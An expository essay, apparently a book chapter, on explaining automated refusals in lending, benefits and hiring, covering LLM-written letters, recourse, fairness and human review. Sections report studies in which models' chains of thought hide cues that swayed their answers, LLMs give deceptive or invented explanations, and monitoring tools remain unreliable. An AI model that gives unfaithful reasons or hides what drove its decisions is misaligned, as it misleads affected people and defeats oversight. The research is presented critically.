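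Bordt and colleagues go too far, however, when they call explanations useless once an examiner has access. Testing thousands of records for bias will not reveal that one applicant's missed payment belongs on someone else's file, but a letter that mentions the payment might lead her to notice the error. The letter also gives the examiner a specific claim to check. The examiner can remove the missed payment from the applicant's data, run the tool and see whether the score is 58, as the letter claims. She can check whether the missed payment was the "main" reason only if the lender set a convention beforehand for what counts as "main".

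The examiner also can't tell from access to the tool whether the lender should have used a different model. If a model performs well on the lender's own data, she has little basis for calling it inappropriate. To judge the choice, she would need records of which other models the lender tried and why it rejected them.

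## Can a language model supply the explanation?

A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can turn the figures used in a lender's refusal into a clear, courteous letter within seconds. Such letters could replace the stock phrases that lenders now attach to reason codes, and they seem to satisfy laws that require plain language. But the lender must vouch for every statement in a letter it sends, possibly under oath if the applicant sues.

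Whether the lender can do that depends on what made the decision. If a scorecard or written rules determined the outcome and the language model only worded the result, someone can compare the letter with a calculation made outside the language model. If the language model made the decision from the file and then generated the reasons, there is no separate calculation to compare the reasons with.

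### A true reason, then a second refusal

Suppose a family in the United States applies for public housing with net assets above the $100,000 limit and a home it could live in. Under federal rules, either fact bars it from admission. Given the rules and the application, Gemma-4-12B, a small language model from Google, wrote that the family's assets were over the limit. This explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but it didn't mention the home. If the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

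The case comes from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), which tested twenty language models on invented applications under seven real sets of rules. Three sets determine eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the US, and four control access to computer systems. The models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. Because the rules are exact, a program could work out which changes would have reversed each refusal.

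Arunkumar calls the property that the housing explanation lacked "recourse validity". An explanation has it if the person could reverse the decision by changing only facts that the explanation cites, while still asking for the same thing. In symbols:

RV(e) = 1 ⇔ there is a y such that D(y) = allow, and y matches x on every fact outside Δ

Here e is the explanation, x is the application, and D is the decision under the rules. y is the altered application, and Δ is the set of cited facts that the person may change. For the housing explanation, Δ contains only the family's assets. No value of the assets leads to admission while the family still owns the home, so RV is 0.

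The same condition has a second form that makes failures easier to predict. Arunkumar defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other facts are. An explanation gives recourse exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason:

RV(e) = 1 ⇔ Δ ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every reason R

The loan applicant's case differs in structure from the family's, though the two look similar. Only the combination of her debts and the missed payment takes her below the pass mark, so she would have passed with typical debts or without the missed payment. Her refusal therefore has one reason, which contains two facts.

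| Case | Reasons for refusal | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Housing family | {assets}; {home} | Changing both |
| Loan applicant | {debts, missed payment} | Changing either |
| Loan applicant, if the lender also refused everyone with less than a year in the job | {debts, missed payment}; {time in job} | Changing her time in the job and one of the other two |

A letter that cited her debts would give her recourse in the second case but not in the third, although it would be equally true in both. A letter that cited only her short time in the job would not give her recourse even under the lender's actual tool.

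Written eligibility rules tend to resemble the housing case, because any one disqualifying condition is enough for a refusal. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had several reasons, stating only one almost never gave recourse. The exception was a system for controlling access to software projects, where every reason included the same fact about the user's role. Arunkumar counted possible combinations of facts, not real applicants, so the test does not show how many families are in this position.

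### Checking for truth misses the problem

An organisation that uses a language model for its letters would probably check whether the stated reasons are true. Arunkumar tested how well such checks separate explanations that give recourse from those that don't. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen explanation with recourse than to a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

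One check is whether the explanation states a reason for the refusal. This worked well when the refusal had only one reason, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the smaller models. When there were several reasons, the AUROC was 0.49 across all 20 models, no better than chance. Nearly 18,000 of the explanations for refusals with several reasons stated at least one reason completely and correctly, but 37 per cent of those would still have left the person with a refusal.

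Using another language model to check explanations did not help when it was asked the wrong question. Asked to rate explanations for correctness from 1 to 5, three models gave 84 to 89 per cent of them a 4 or 5. When asked instead whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reached an AUROC of 0.97, but one of the other two reached only 0.67. An agency would therefore need exact answers for some cases to test a particular checker before trusting it.

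The strongest commercial models in the test gave recourse in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranged from 23 to 97 per cent. All of them did worse as the reasons multiplied:

| Number of reasons | Smaller open models | Open models with reasoning switched on | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
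| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 refusals. The commercial models also wrote out little or no reasoning before they answered. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76 to 93 per cent on these hardest cases, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 76 to 78 per cent.

### What improved the explanations

When Arunkumar told three of the smaller models to say exactly what the person would need to change, recourse barely changed. Telling models to name every rule that caused the refusal raised recourse by between 14 and 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent. However, the smaller models' explanations became longer, and most also contained a larger share of irrelevant facts.

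Switching on reasoning raised the scores of four open models from between 40 and 77 per cent to between 89 and 99 per cent. Two models with both reasoning and the instruction to name every rule scored 97 to 98 per cent, but they still failed in at least a tenth of cases with four or more reasons.

An agency that runs its own rules as software can do better by computing the reasons and giving them to the language model. Three small models that were given the full list of reasons averaged 95 per cent. The strongest open model fell from 97 to 58 per cent, and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing, when it was given the application and the decision but not the rules. A deployer that asks a language model to explain a supplier's secret tool faces much the same problem, and nobody at the deployer can correct the result.

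Recourse validity is also a lenient measure, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the facts it cites would work, even if it recommends a different change. Arunkumar therefore applied the changes that the explanations proposed and ran the rules again. When three small models had to work out what the person should change, their advice worked in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. Even when they were given a correct minimum change and only had to put it into words, their advice worked in 30 to 69 per cent of cases.

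An official could truthfully swear that the housing family's assets exceeded the limit, yet the family might still spend months, and perhaps some of its savings, on an application that was bound to fail. Official guidance can lead to the same result without any software. Arunkumar points out that a lender that stops at four reasons, as the commentary on Regulation B suggests, may leave out one that is enough for a refusal.

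Sometimes no letter can offer recourse. A benefit applicant cannot change her age, and some convictions permanently exclude a person from public housing. The useful explanation is then that no change would help, but Arunkumar did not measure whether language models give that explanation. For other refusals, Arunkumar recommends naming every reason or at least saying that there are others. This is sound advice for benefits but less so for computer security, where a complete list of reasons could help an intruder.

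### Turning Shapley values into a letter

With a machine-learning tool, a lender would instead give the language model the tool's Shapley values, which divide the lost points among the applicant's features, because the tool has no list of rules to provide. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested this in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* with five language models and the cases of 400 people for whom a tool had predicted a bad outcome. The cases came from four datasets, including the one of 1,000 German loan applicants that Bordt and colleagues had used.

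Each language model received the person's data, averages for the people the tool had accepted, and the three features with the largest Shapley values. It then wrote an explanation of no more than 250 words. One letter stated that the applicant's requested term of 48 months was far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. This is much more informative than a stock phrase such as "length of loan".

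To see whether the letters were accurate, the team had a sixth model extract each claim and compared the claims with the original values. The results for the German loan applicants were:

| Model | Direction of the feature's effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 70.3% |
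| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Across all four datasets, the share of correct directions ranged from 71.2 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 98.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models released by the end of 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But even at 98 per cent, 100 letters with three features each would contain about six wrong directions. A lender that sends thousands of letters would have to find those errors before its customers did.

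In 86 per cent of the cases where a letter got the direction wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common error a "plausible falsehood". In the German data, for example, the tool counted a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour, which sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly.

This is the nonintuitive kind of rule that Selbst and Barocas described, and a language model may replace it with a more sensible one in its explanation. Regulation B does not allow that substitution. The applicant would also lose her best clue that the tool might be faulty, since she might complain about a strange reason but probably not about a plausible one.

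Some letters contained invented facts. In a third of the student cases, all three main features pointed towards passing, so the information supplied gave no obvious reason for the unfavourable prediction. In these cases, two models from the company Mistral described good records as risks and wrote to students who had never failed a class about past challenges. GPT-4o mini wrote to employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

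### Checks that a lender could run

A program can catch many of these errors before a letter goes out. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a 2026 paper, describes a checker that extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft, compares them with the Shapley values, and sends corrections back to the model that wrote the draft. Fixed rules can generate the corrections, so this step doesn't need a language model.

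*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) adds a test of arithmetic. The starting score, the stated contributions and any remainder must add up to the final score, and every number in the text must come from the original calculation. A letter to the loan applicant would pass if it gave this account:

70 − 15 (debts) − 20 (missed payment) − 2 (time in job) = 33

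If it blamed her debts for 20 points, the sum would come to 28 and the lender would know that something was wrong.

Such a check cannot detect unsupported claims in the words around the numbers. A language model might write that the applicant's short time in her job "suggests an unstable income". The sum would still be right, but the tool never estimated how stable her income was. The phrase also commits the lender, in Schauer's sense, to a general view about new employees that perhaps nobody at the bank holds. It is therefore safest for the letter to explain why a factor matters only if the lender has written and approved that explanation itself.

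Readers seem to benefit from continuous prose. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining predictions to doctors, produced narratives that scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the bare Shapley values. The largest gap was in how well the explanation made sense. But the narratives covered only features that accounted for about 94 per cent of the total Shapley weight. A lender could send a narrative letter with the Shapley values attached, so that a complaint handler or a court can compare them.

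### Do different people get different letters?

A lender's stock phrases are the same for everyone, but a language model writes each letter afresh, so its explanation may depend on who the person is. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 pairs of cases about hiring, medical care, credit and legal risk. The two cases in each pair differed only in a sign of the person's group, such as a name. The prompt stated the decision, and the model only had to explain it.

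The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, though the median gap was 13.5. Veldanda reports that the gaps were statistically significant on all eight measures, including tone and reading level. That result is weaker than it sounds because the analysis ignored which explanation was longer and counted every difference as a positive gap. Any two prompts with different names would produce some gap, even if both names belonged to the same group, and the study does not describe a same-group comparison.

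Directional differences are more informative but fewer. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave slightly more separate points. Explanations for Muslims gave 1.55 fewer points than those for Christians, though only eight case templates tested religion. Explanations for racial minorities were about two words shorter than those for white people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the 25 directional comparisons passed the usual threshold for significance, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

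The choice of model made a larger difference. The average gap was 74 words for Qwen3 32B, which sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. It was under 13 words for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Veldanda also told the two models with the largest gaps to ignore personal characteristics or to explain decisions to everyone in equal detail. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length or tone.

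Van den Bulck and colleagues traced the causes of such differences by giving a model someone's real sex, age or race, then leaving it out, then replacing it with another. When GPT-4.1 explained predictions about students, it wrote less positively about boys than about girls. The difference disappeared when the girls were relabelled as boys, so the label had caused it.

In law school cases, 38 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision, compared with 12 per cent of its letters to white applicants. The statement took up space, and letters containing it explained fewer of the applicant's other features. A careful lender should not want to swear to such a statement either, because the language model's only basis for it was that the tool did not receive race as an input. A tool can still rely on another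 feature that stands in for race.

Hiding these characteristics from the language model removed most differences in tone and content, but not the differences in accuracy. GPT-4o mini tended to misread a particular range of work experience, and more women than men fell within that range. It therefore described the direction of the most important feature correctly for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men, regardless of the label. The two most accurate models had no such gaps. A deployer would need to compare both decisions and letters across groups, because a tool that refuses men and women at the same rate could still send women less accurate reasons.

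### When the language model makes the decision

Instead of a scoring tool, an employer might use a language model to read each job application, reject the weaker candidates and give reasons. Many models now write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This appears to record the reasons that led to the decision, and a statistical tool has no such record.

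Researchers test whether that record is faithful by planting a cue:

1. They ask the model a question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that an expert favours a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests, they conclude that the cue influenced it.
4. They then check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the cue.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that such cues could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In some of their tests the answer followed a social stereotype, but the model gave other reasons for it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a cue had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

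Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 exam questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed the answer in more than 10,000 cases. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases. How a model was trained mattered more than its size. When the cue was a suggested answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in only 53.9 per cent of cases. A manager's note on a job application saying that the candidate seems weak would be a similar cue.

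By a count of keywords, the models also acknowledged the cue in about 87.5 per cent of their working text but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave most things out, and a longer text is more likely to contain a keyword. Either way, a rejected candidate would normally receive only the answer. An employer that wants to defend its decisions should therefore keep the working, though a court might then order the employer to disclose it.

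These percentages are less exact than they look. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exam questions also have one right answer, whereas a decision to reject a candidate may rest on many small considerations. Some researchers argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still help people spot misconduct, which is a fair reason to read it for warning signs. But it doesn't help an employer that has to swear that its letter gives the real reasons, because even if the model acknowledges nine out of ten cues, the employer can't tell which explanations leave one out.

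The newest models may be harder to check in this way. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about the model than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the UK government, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

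The employer can still test the language model as a black box. It can remove the manager's note or change the candidate's name, then run the application several times, since the output may vary. If the letter says that two more years of experience would have been enough, the employer can add them and check whether the decision changes. It should not rely on the letter's claim without testing it. Arunkumar cites several studies which found that language models often wrongly predict what would change their own decisions, though larger models do better.

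A safer design keeps the decision out of the language model. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short computer program, and the program produces the answer. Anyone can read the program, and because it produces the answer, it is a faithful explanation of that answer. An employer could have a language model extract each candidate's qualifications and years of experience, then use a scorecard to decide. A candidate could dispute a wrongly extracted fact, and the employer could attest under oath to the points awarded. The method does not suit open-ended judgements that nobody can write down as a program, such as whether a cover letter is persuasive.

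### Translating a model's internal activity into text

A model's own account might matter less if someone could read its internal workings directly. A language model converts the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and works with these to produce its output (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into ordinary sentences.

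The method uses two more language models. One receives a list of activations, h, and writes a description, z. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards both for making the average error as small as possible:

error = ‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

If the second model can rebuild the numbers well, the description must have preserved much of the information in them. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable mainly by first training the models on summaries of ordinary text.

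The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages. In another test, they replaced a rabbit with a mouse in a description and fed the difference back into the model. This changed the rhyme the model was about to write, but only about half the time.

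The most interesting result for an employer is that the descriptions can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the text. If a model that screens job applications represented a candidate's sex internally, the employer would have reason to check whether its letter about "relevant experience" gave the real basis for the decision. But the representation alone wouldn't prove that the candidate's sex affected the decision. To test that, the employer would have to change the details that reveal the candidate's sex and run the application again.

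The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and they look for claims that recur across neighbouring words. This level of accuracy may be enough for a researcher looking for a lead, but a refusal letter needs correct details, because an applicant who had missed a phone bill could do little with a letter about a missed mortgage payment.

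Anthropic's assessment is similarly cautious. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that tools which translate internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors that the company runs on its models, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's team had also shifted from trying to fully explain how neural networks work to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and several colleagues.

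Most deployers could not use these tools on a commercial model, because they see only the text it produces. Anthropic has released translators for several open models, so an employer that runs one of those models could use the translations to choose which rejections to test again. The employer could then swear to the test results, but not to the accuracy of the translations.

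## Do explanations help the responsible human catch errors?

Many laws on decision tools depend on a person who reviews the tool's output and can reject it. If the loan applicant's score of 33 is wrong, an explanation of the score is supposed to help a loan officer notice. But experiments have mostly found that explanations make people more willing to accept a tool's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

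### What the law expects of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to tools such as credit scoring from December 2027, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

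Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since someone can know about the bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between developers and deployers. The developer can add a warning to the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer has to finish in a day.

Colorado's new act, which also governs the notices that deployers send, is more specific about the review itself. The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who:

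- has the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the tool's output;
- has enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the principal factors behind its output.

To meet this standard, a loan officer would have to look at evidence such as bank statements and payslips, not just reread the score. But people get this review only on request and where commercially reasonable. Deployers must keep records showing that they complied, but the act does not expressly require those records to include the reviewer's reasoning. It may therefore be hard to prove that a reviewer defaulted to the output.

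In the UK and Australia, people may be able to challenge an official's decision in court if she relied on software instead of using her own discretion. Pasquale, drawing on the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng, notes that US law has no equivalent doctrine.

### A readable formula and a strange flat

Laws that require reviewers to understand a tool are based on the assumption that understanding it will help them spot its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption in four online experiments with 3,800 people.

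In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York. Four groups had help from a model, and a fifth had none. The model used either two features or eight, and some groups could see its formula, while others saw only its predictions. For nearly every flat, the four groups saw the same prediction, so any difference between them came from how the researchers had presented the model.

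People who could see the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula, including the $350,000 figure, corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw lower prices closer to the US average. For another unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

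Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual flat. In their fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that a flat had a peculiar layout. For those participants, the difference between the readable model and the black box almost disappeared. A short warning that an applicant's file is unusual might likewise help a loan officer more than the tool's full formula.

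### Explanations that support wrong answers

Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI alone usually did better than people did with its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time by themselves and 74.6 per cent with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time. An explanation could improve such results by persuading people to follow the AI more often, without helping them catch its errors.

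In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some of them also saw an explanation. On the review tasks, people could earn the largest bonuses only by doing better than the AI.

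People working alone on beer reviews were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's answer and its confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Adding an explanation of the answer changed this to 88 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

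The results were similar for the logic questions, which are closer to legal work because their explanations were short written arguments. The researchers had prepared a supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Similarly, a language model produces a supporting argument when someone asks it to justify a decision that has already gone wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to trust it less.

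Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to whether explanations work. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw one set of expert-written explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The decisions of the group that saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these participants were laypeople doing small online tasks, and professionals might do better. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients, the clinicians also saw predictions from either an ordinary AI model or one deliberately biased,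 for example to favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. In half of the experimental conditions, the predictions were explained with heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
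| Ordinary | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Showing clinicians the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points they lost by seeing the biased model's predictions, and even that improvement could have been due to chance. The heat maps should have exposed the bias, because they could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The clinicians were working from written cases, and at a bedside they would have more evidence but less time.

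### Explanations in fluent prose

An explanation in sentences can make people rely more on a wrong answer, even though a loan officer might find it easier to judge than a heat map. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested how 308 people used a language model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

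Contradictions are therefore a useful warning, and smoother writing may remove them. Language models also sometimes replace a tool's strange reason with a more plausible one, as they did in some of the letters about German loan applicants. A reviewer who might have questioned the strange reason would then see nothing wrong.

Explanations help when a reviewer can use them to check the answer more easily than she could work it out herself. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in a study using mazes, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). On hard mazes, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when its explanation made the suggested route easy to check. On easy mazes, the explanation made little difference because people could check the answer without it.

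By this measure, "she missed a payment in March" is a useful explanation for a loan officer, who can look up the payment in a minute. "Her short time in the job lowered her score by 2 points" is less useful. The officer can confirm how long the applicant has had the job, but she can't tell from one file whether new employees are more likely to default.

### Nevada's five-minute rulings

Nevada's plan to have human referees approve AI-drafted rulings on unemployment benefits relies on this kind of review. In 2024, the employment department's IT administrator said the plan would cut the average time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

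In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the referee's review could add 10 to 30 minutes to those five minutes. Rulings without AI took from 10 minutes to several hours. At those rates, a ruling that once took three hours would take 15 to 35 minutes, but a simple one could take longer than before.

Checking the transcript and documents properly would take up much of the time the system is meant to save the referee. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* quotes Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, as saying the department would save the time it hoped for only "if the review is very cursory". A colleague added that a district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If the system invented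 a fact and the referee missed it, a court might be unable to correct the ruling.

The contract required the system to get nine out of ten decisions right, as judged by state workers, though the department wanted a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught half of them, 50 people would still receive a wrong ruling. In tests, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said it had fixed both problems.

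The department had planned to start using the system within months of signing the contract in August 2024. It claimed in a technology award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada DETR, 2025), to have cut the turnaround time for decisions by up to 75 per cent. But the system was still weeks away from use in March 2026, so the claim could at most describe tests. By then the project's total price was $2.6 million, and Sewell said that teaching the AI to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

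In *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll says the department has now introduced the system. He predicts that referees who keep rejecting drafts will know they are slowing down a process built for speed. The department could test this by publishing how often referees change drafts and how often they should have, but it does not appear to have done so.

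### Who takes the blame?

If a referee signs a wrong ruling, the department can say that a trained human made the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human operators of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

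One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected and returned control to pilots who had little practice flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, because automation had given them few chances to do it. Much of the blame still fell on the pilots.

*Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on software for professionals, applies the same idea to legal liability. Technology can reduce people's control over their work while the law still holds them responsible for the results.

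The Nevada referee does have some control, because she can refuse to sign. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on whether she could have found the error with the time and evidence she had. The lender or agency usually remains legally responsible for the decision, so Elish's idea describes who takes the blame in practice better than it describes who pays damages. Who takes the blame also matters to later claimants, because an agency that blames the error on one referee's carelessness may keep using the system that produced it.

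### Can better conditions make review work?

Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments and Nevada's timetable show only that bad review fails. A reviewer with enough time, her own evidence and a duty to record her reasons might do much better. Some evidence supports this, most of it about the order in which people see information.

In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they learned they would get any advice. Those who then saw a readable model corrected its mistakes better than similar participants in the first two experiments. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much practice people had.

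Zana Buçinca and colleagues test this more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received suggestions with explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice, so a deployer that chose its software by asking staff what they liked would probably choose badly.

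This suggests that a benefits agency's referee should write down the key facts and a provisional ruling before opening the AI's draft. But she would then have to do most of the work the software was supposed to save. The agency might reserve this procedure for appeals that depend on disputed facts, and let referees start from the draft in simpler cases.

Evidence independent of the tool can also help reviewers catch errors. Idaho's staff raised most of the disability budgets they reconsidered by hand, so reviewers can overrule a tool when they reassess the person's needs. Those cases may have been unusually strong, though.

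The evidence for recording reasons is weaker. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, describes a proposal she filed in October 2026 for Colorado's rules. It would require deployers to record, at the time of the decision, what the human decision-maker considered. Such records would help a court enforce a duty like the one in *Tickner* and make it harder for a deployer to invent a careful review afterwards. But software can write a reviewer's notes, and nobody seems to have shown that keeping notes makes reviewers catch more errors.

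An agency could test whether its reviewers catch errors by adding drafts with known mistakes to their queues and removing those drafts before they reached any claimant. If the reviewers signed most of the faulty drafts, the agency would know that it could not rely on their signatures, regardless of its written procedures.

### Persuading the affected person

An explanation that makes a reviewer accept a wrong decision may also make the person refused accept it. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, warn that companies could use explanations as "dark patterns", designs that steer people into acting in someone else's interest. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, much like the people in the photocopier queue.

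A survey of several decades of research on explanations found that researchers had increasingly studied how to make explanations more persuasive or raise users' trust, while interest in showing how systems worked had levelled off or fallen. A later study tested whether explanations could make passengers in an automated car comfortable enough not to take the wheel. That may be a sensible aim if the car is driving safely, but the same methods would also reassure passengers if it were not.

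Language models make it easier to write such explanations and tailor them to each reader. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these explanations on 589 people. When an AI wrongly labelled news headlines as true or false, a deceptive explanation misled people more than the wrong label alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, though visibly faulty logic made them less persuasive.

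A lender could discourage complaints without lying. It could send refused applicants several truthful versions of a letter, count the complaints each one drew, and keep the version that drew the fewest. That version might stress the applicant's missed payment and mention the right to appeal only in the last line, yet every statement in it could match the tool's calculation. An examiner would find the problem only by asking why the lender had chosen that wording.

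Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, though they admit they do not yet offer an alternative. Abolishing the right would not help the loan applicant, because a lender that wants fewer complaints could then tell her nothing. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring refusal letters to state prominently what data the lender used and how to challenge the decision. They could also ask to see any tests the lender ran on the letters' wording.

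## Could accuracy and testing replace explanation?

Since explanations can mislead reviewers and discourage complaints, a lender might instead offer proof that its tool works. It could publish how often the tool's predictions come true, let auditors test it and pay for any harm it causes. If nobody can understand how the most accurate tool works, requiring one that people can understand means accepting more mistakes. A lender that decides 100,000 applications a year makes 1,000 more mistakes for every percentage point of accuracy it gives up. Some of those mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid, and they won't learn from their refusal letters that a more accurate tool would have accepted them.

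### Treatments that work before anyone knows why

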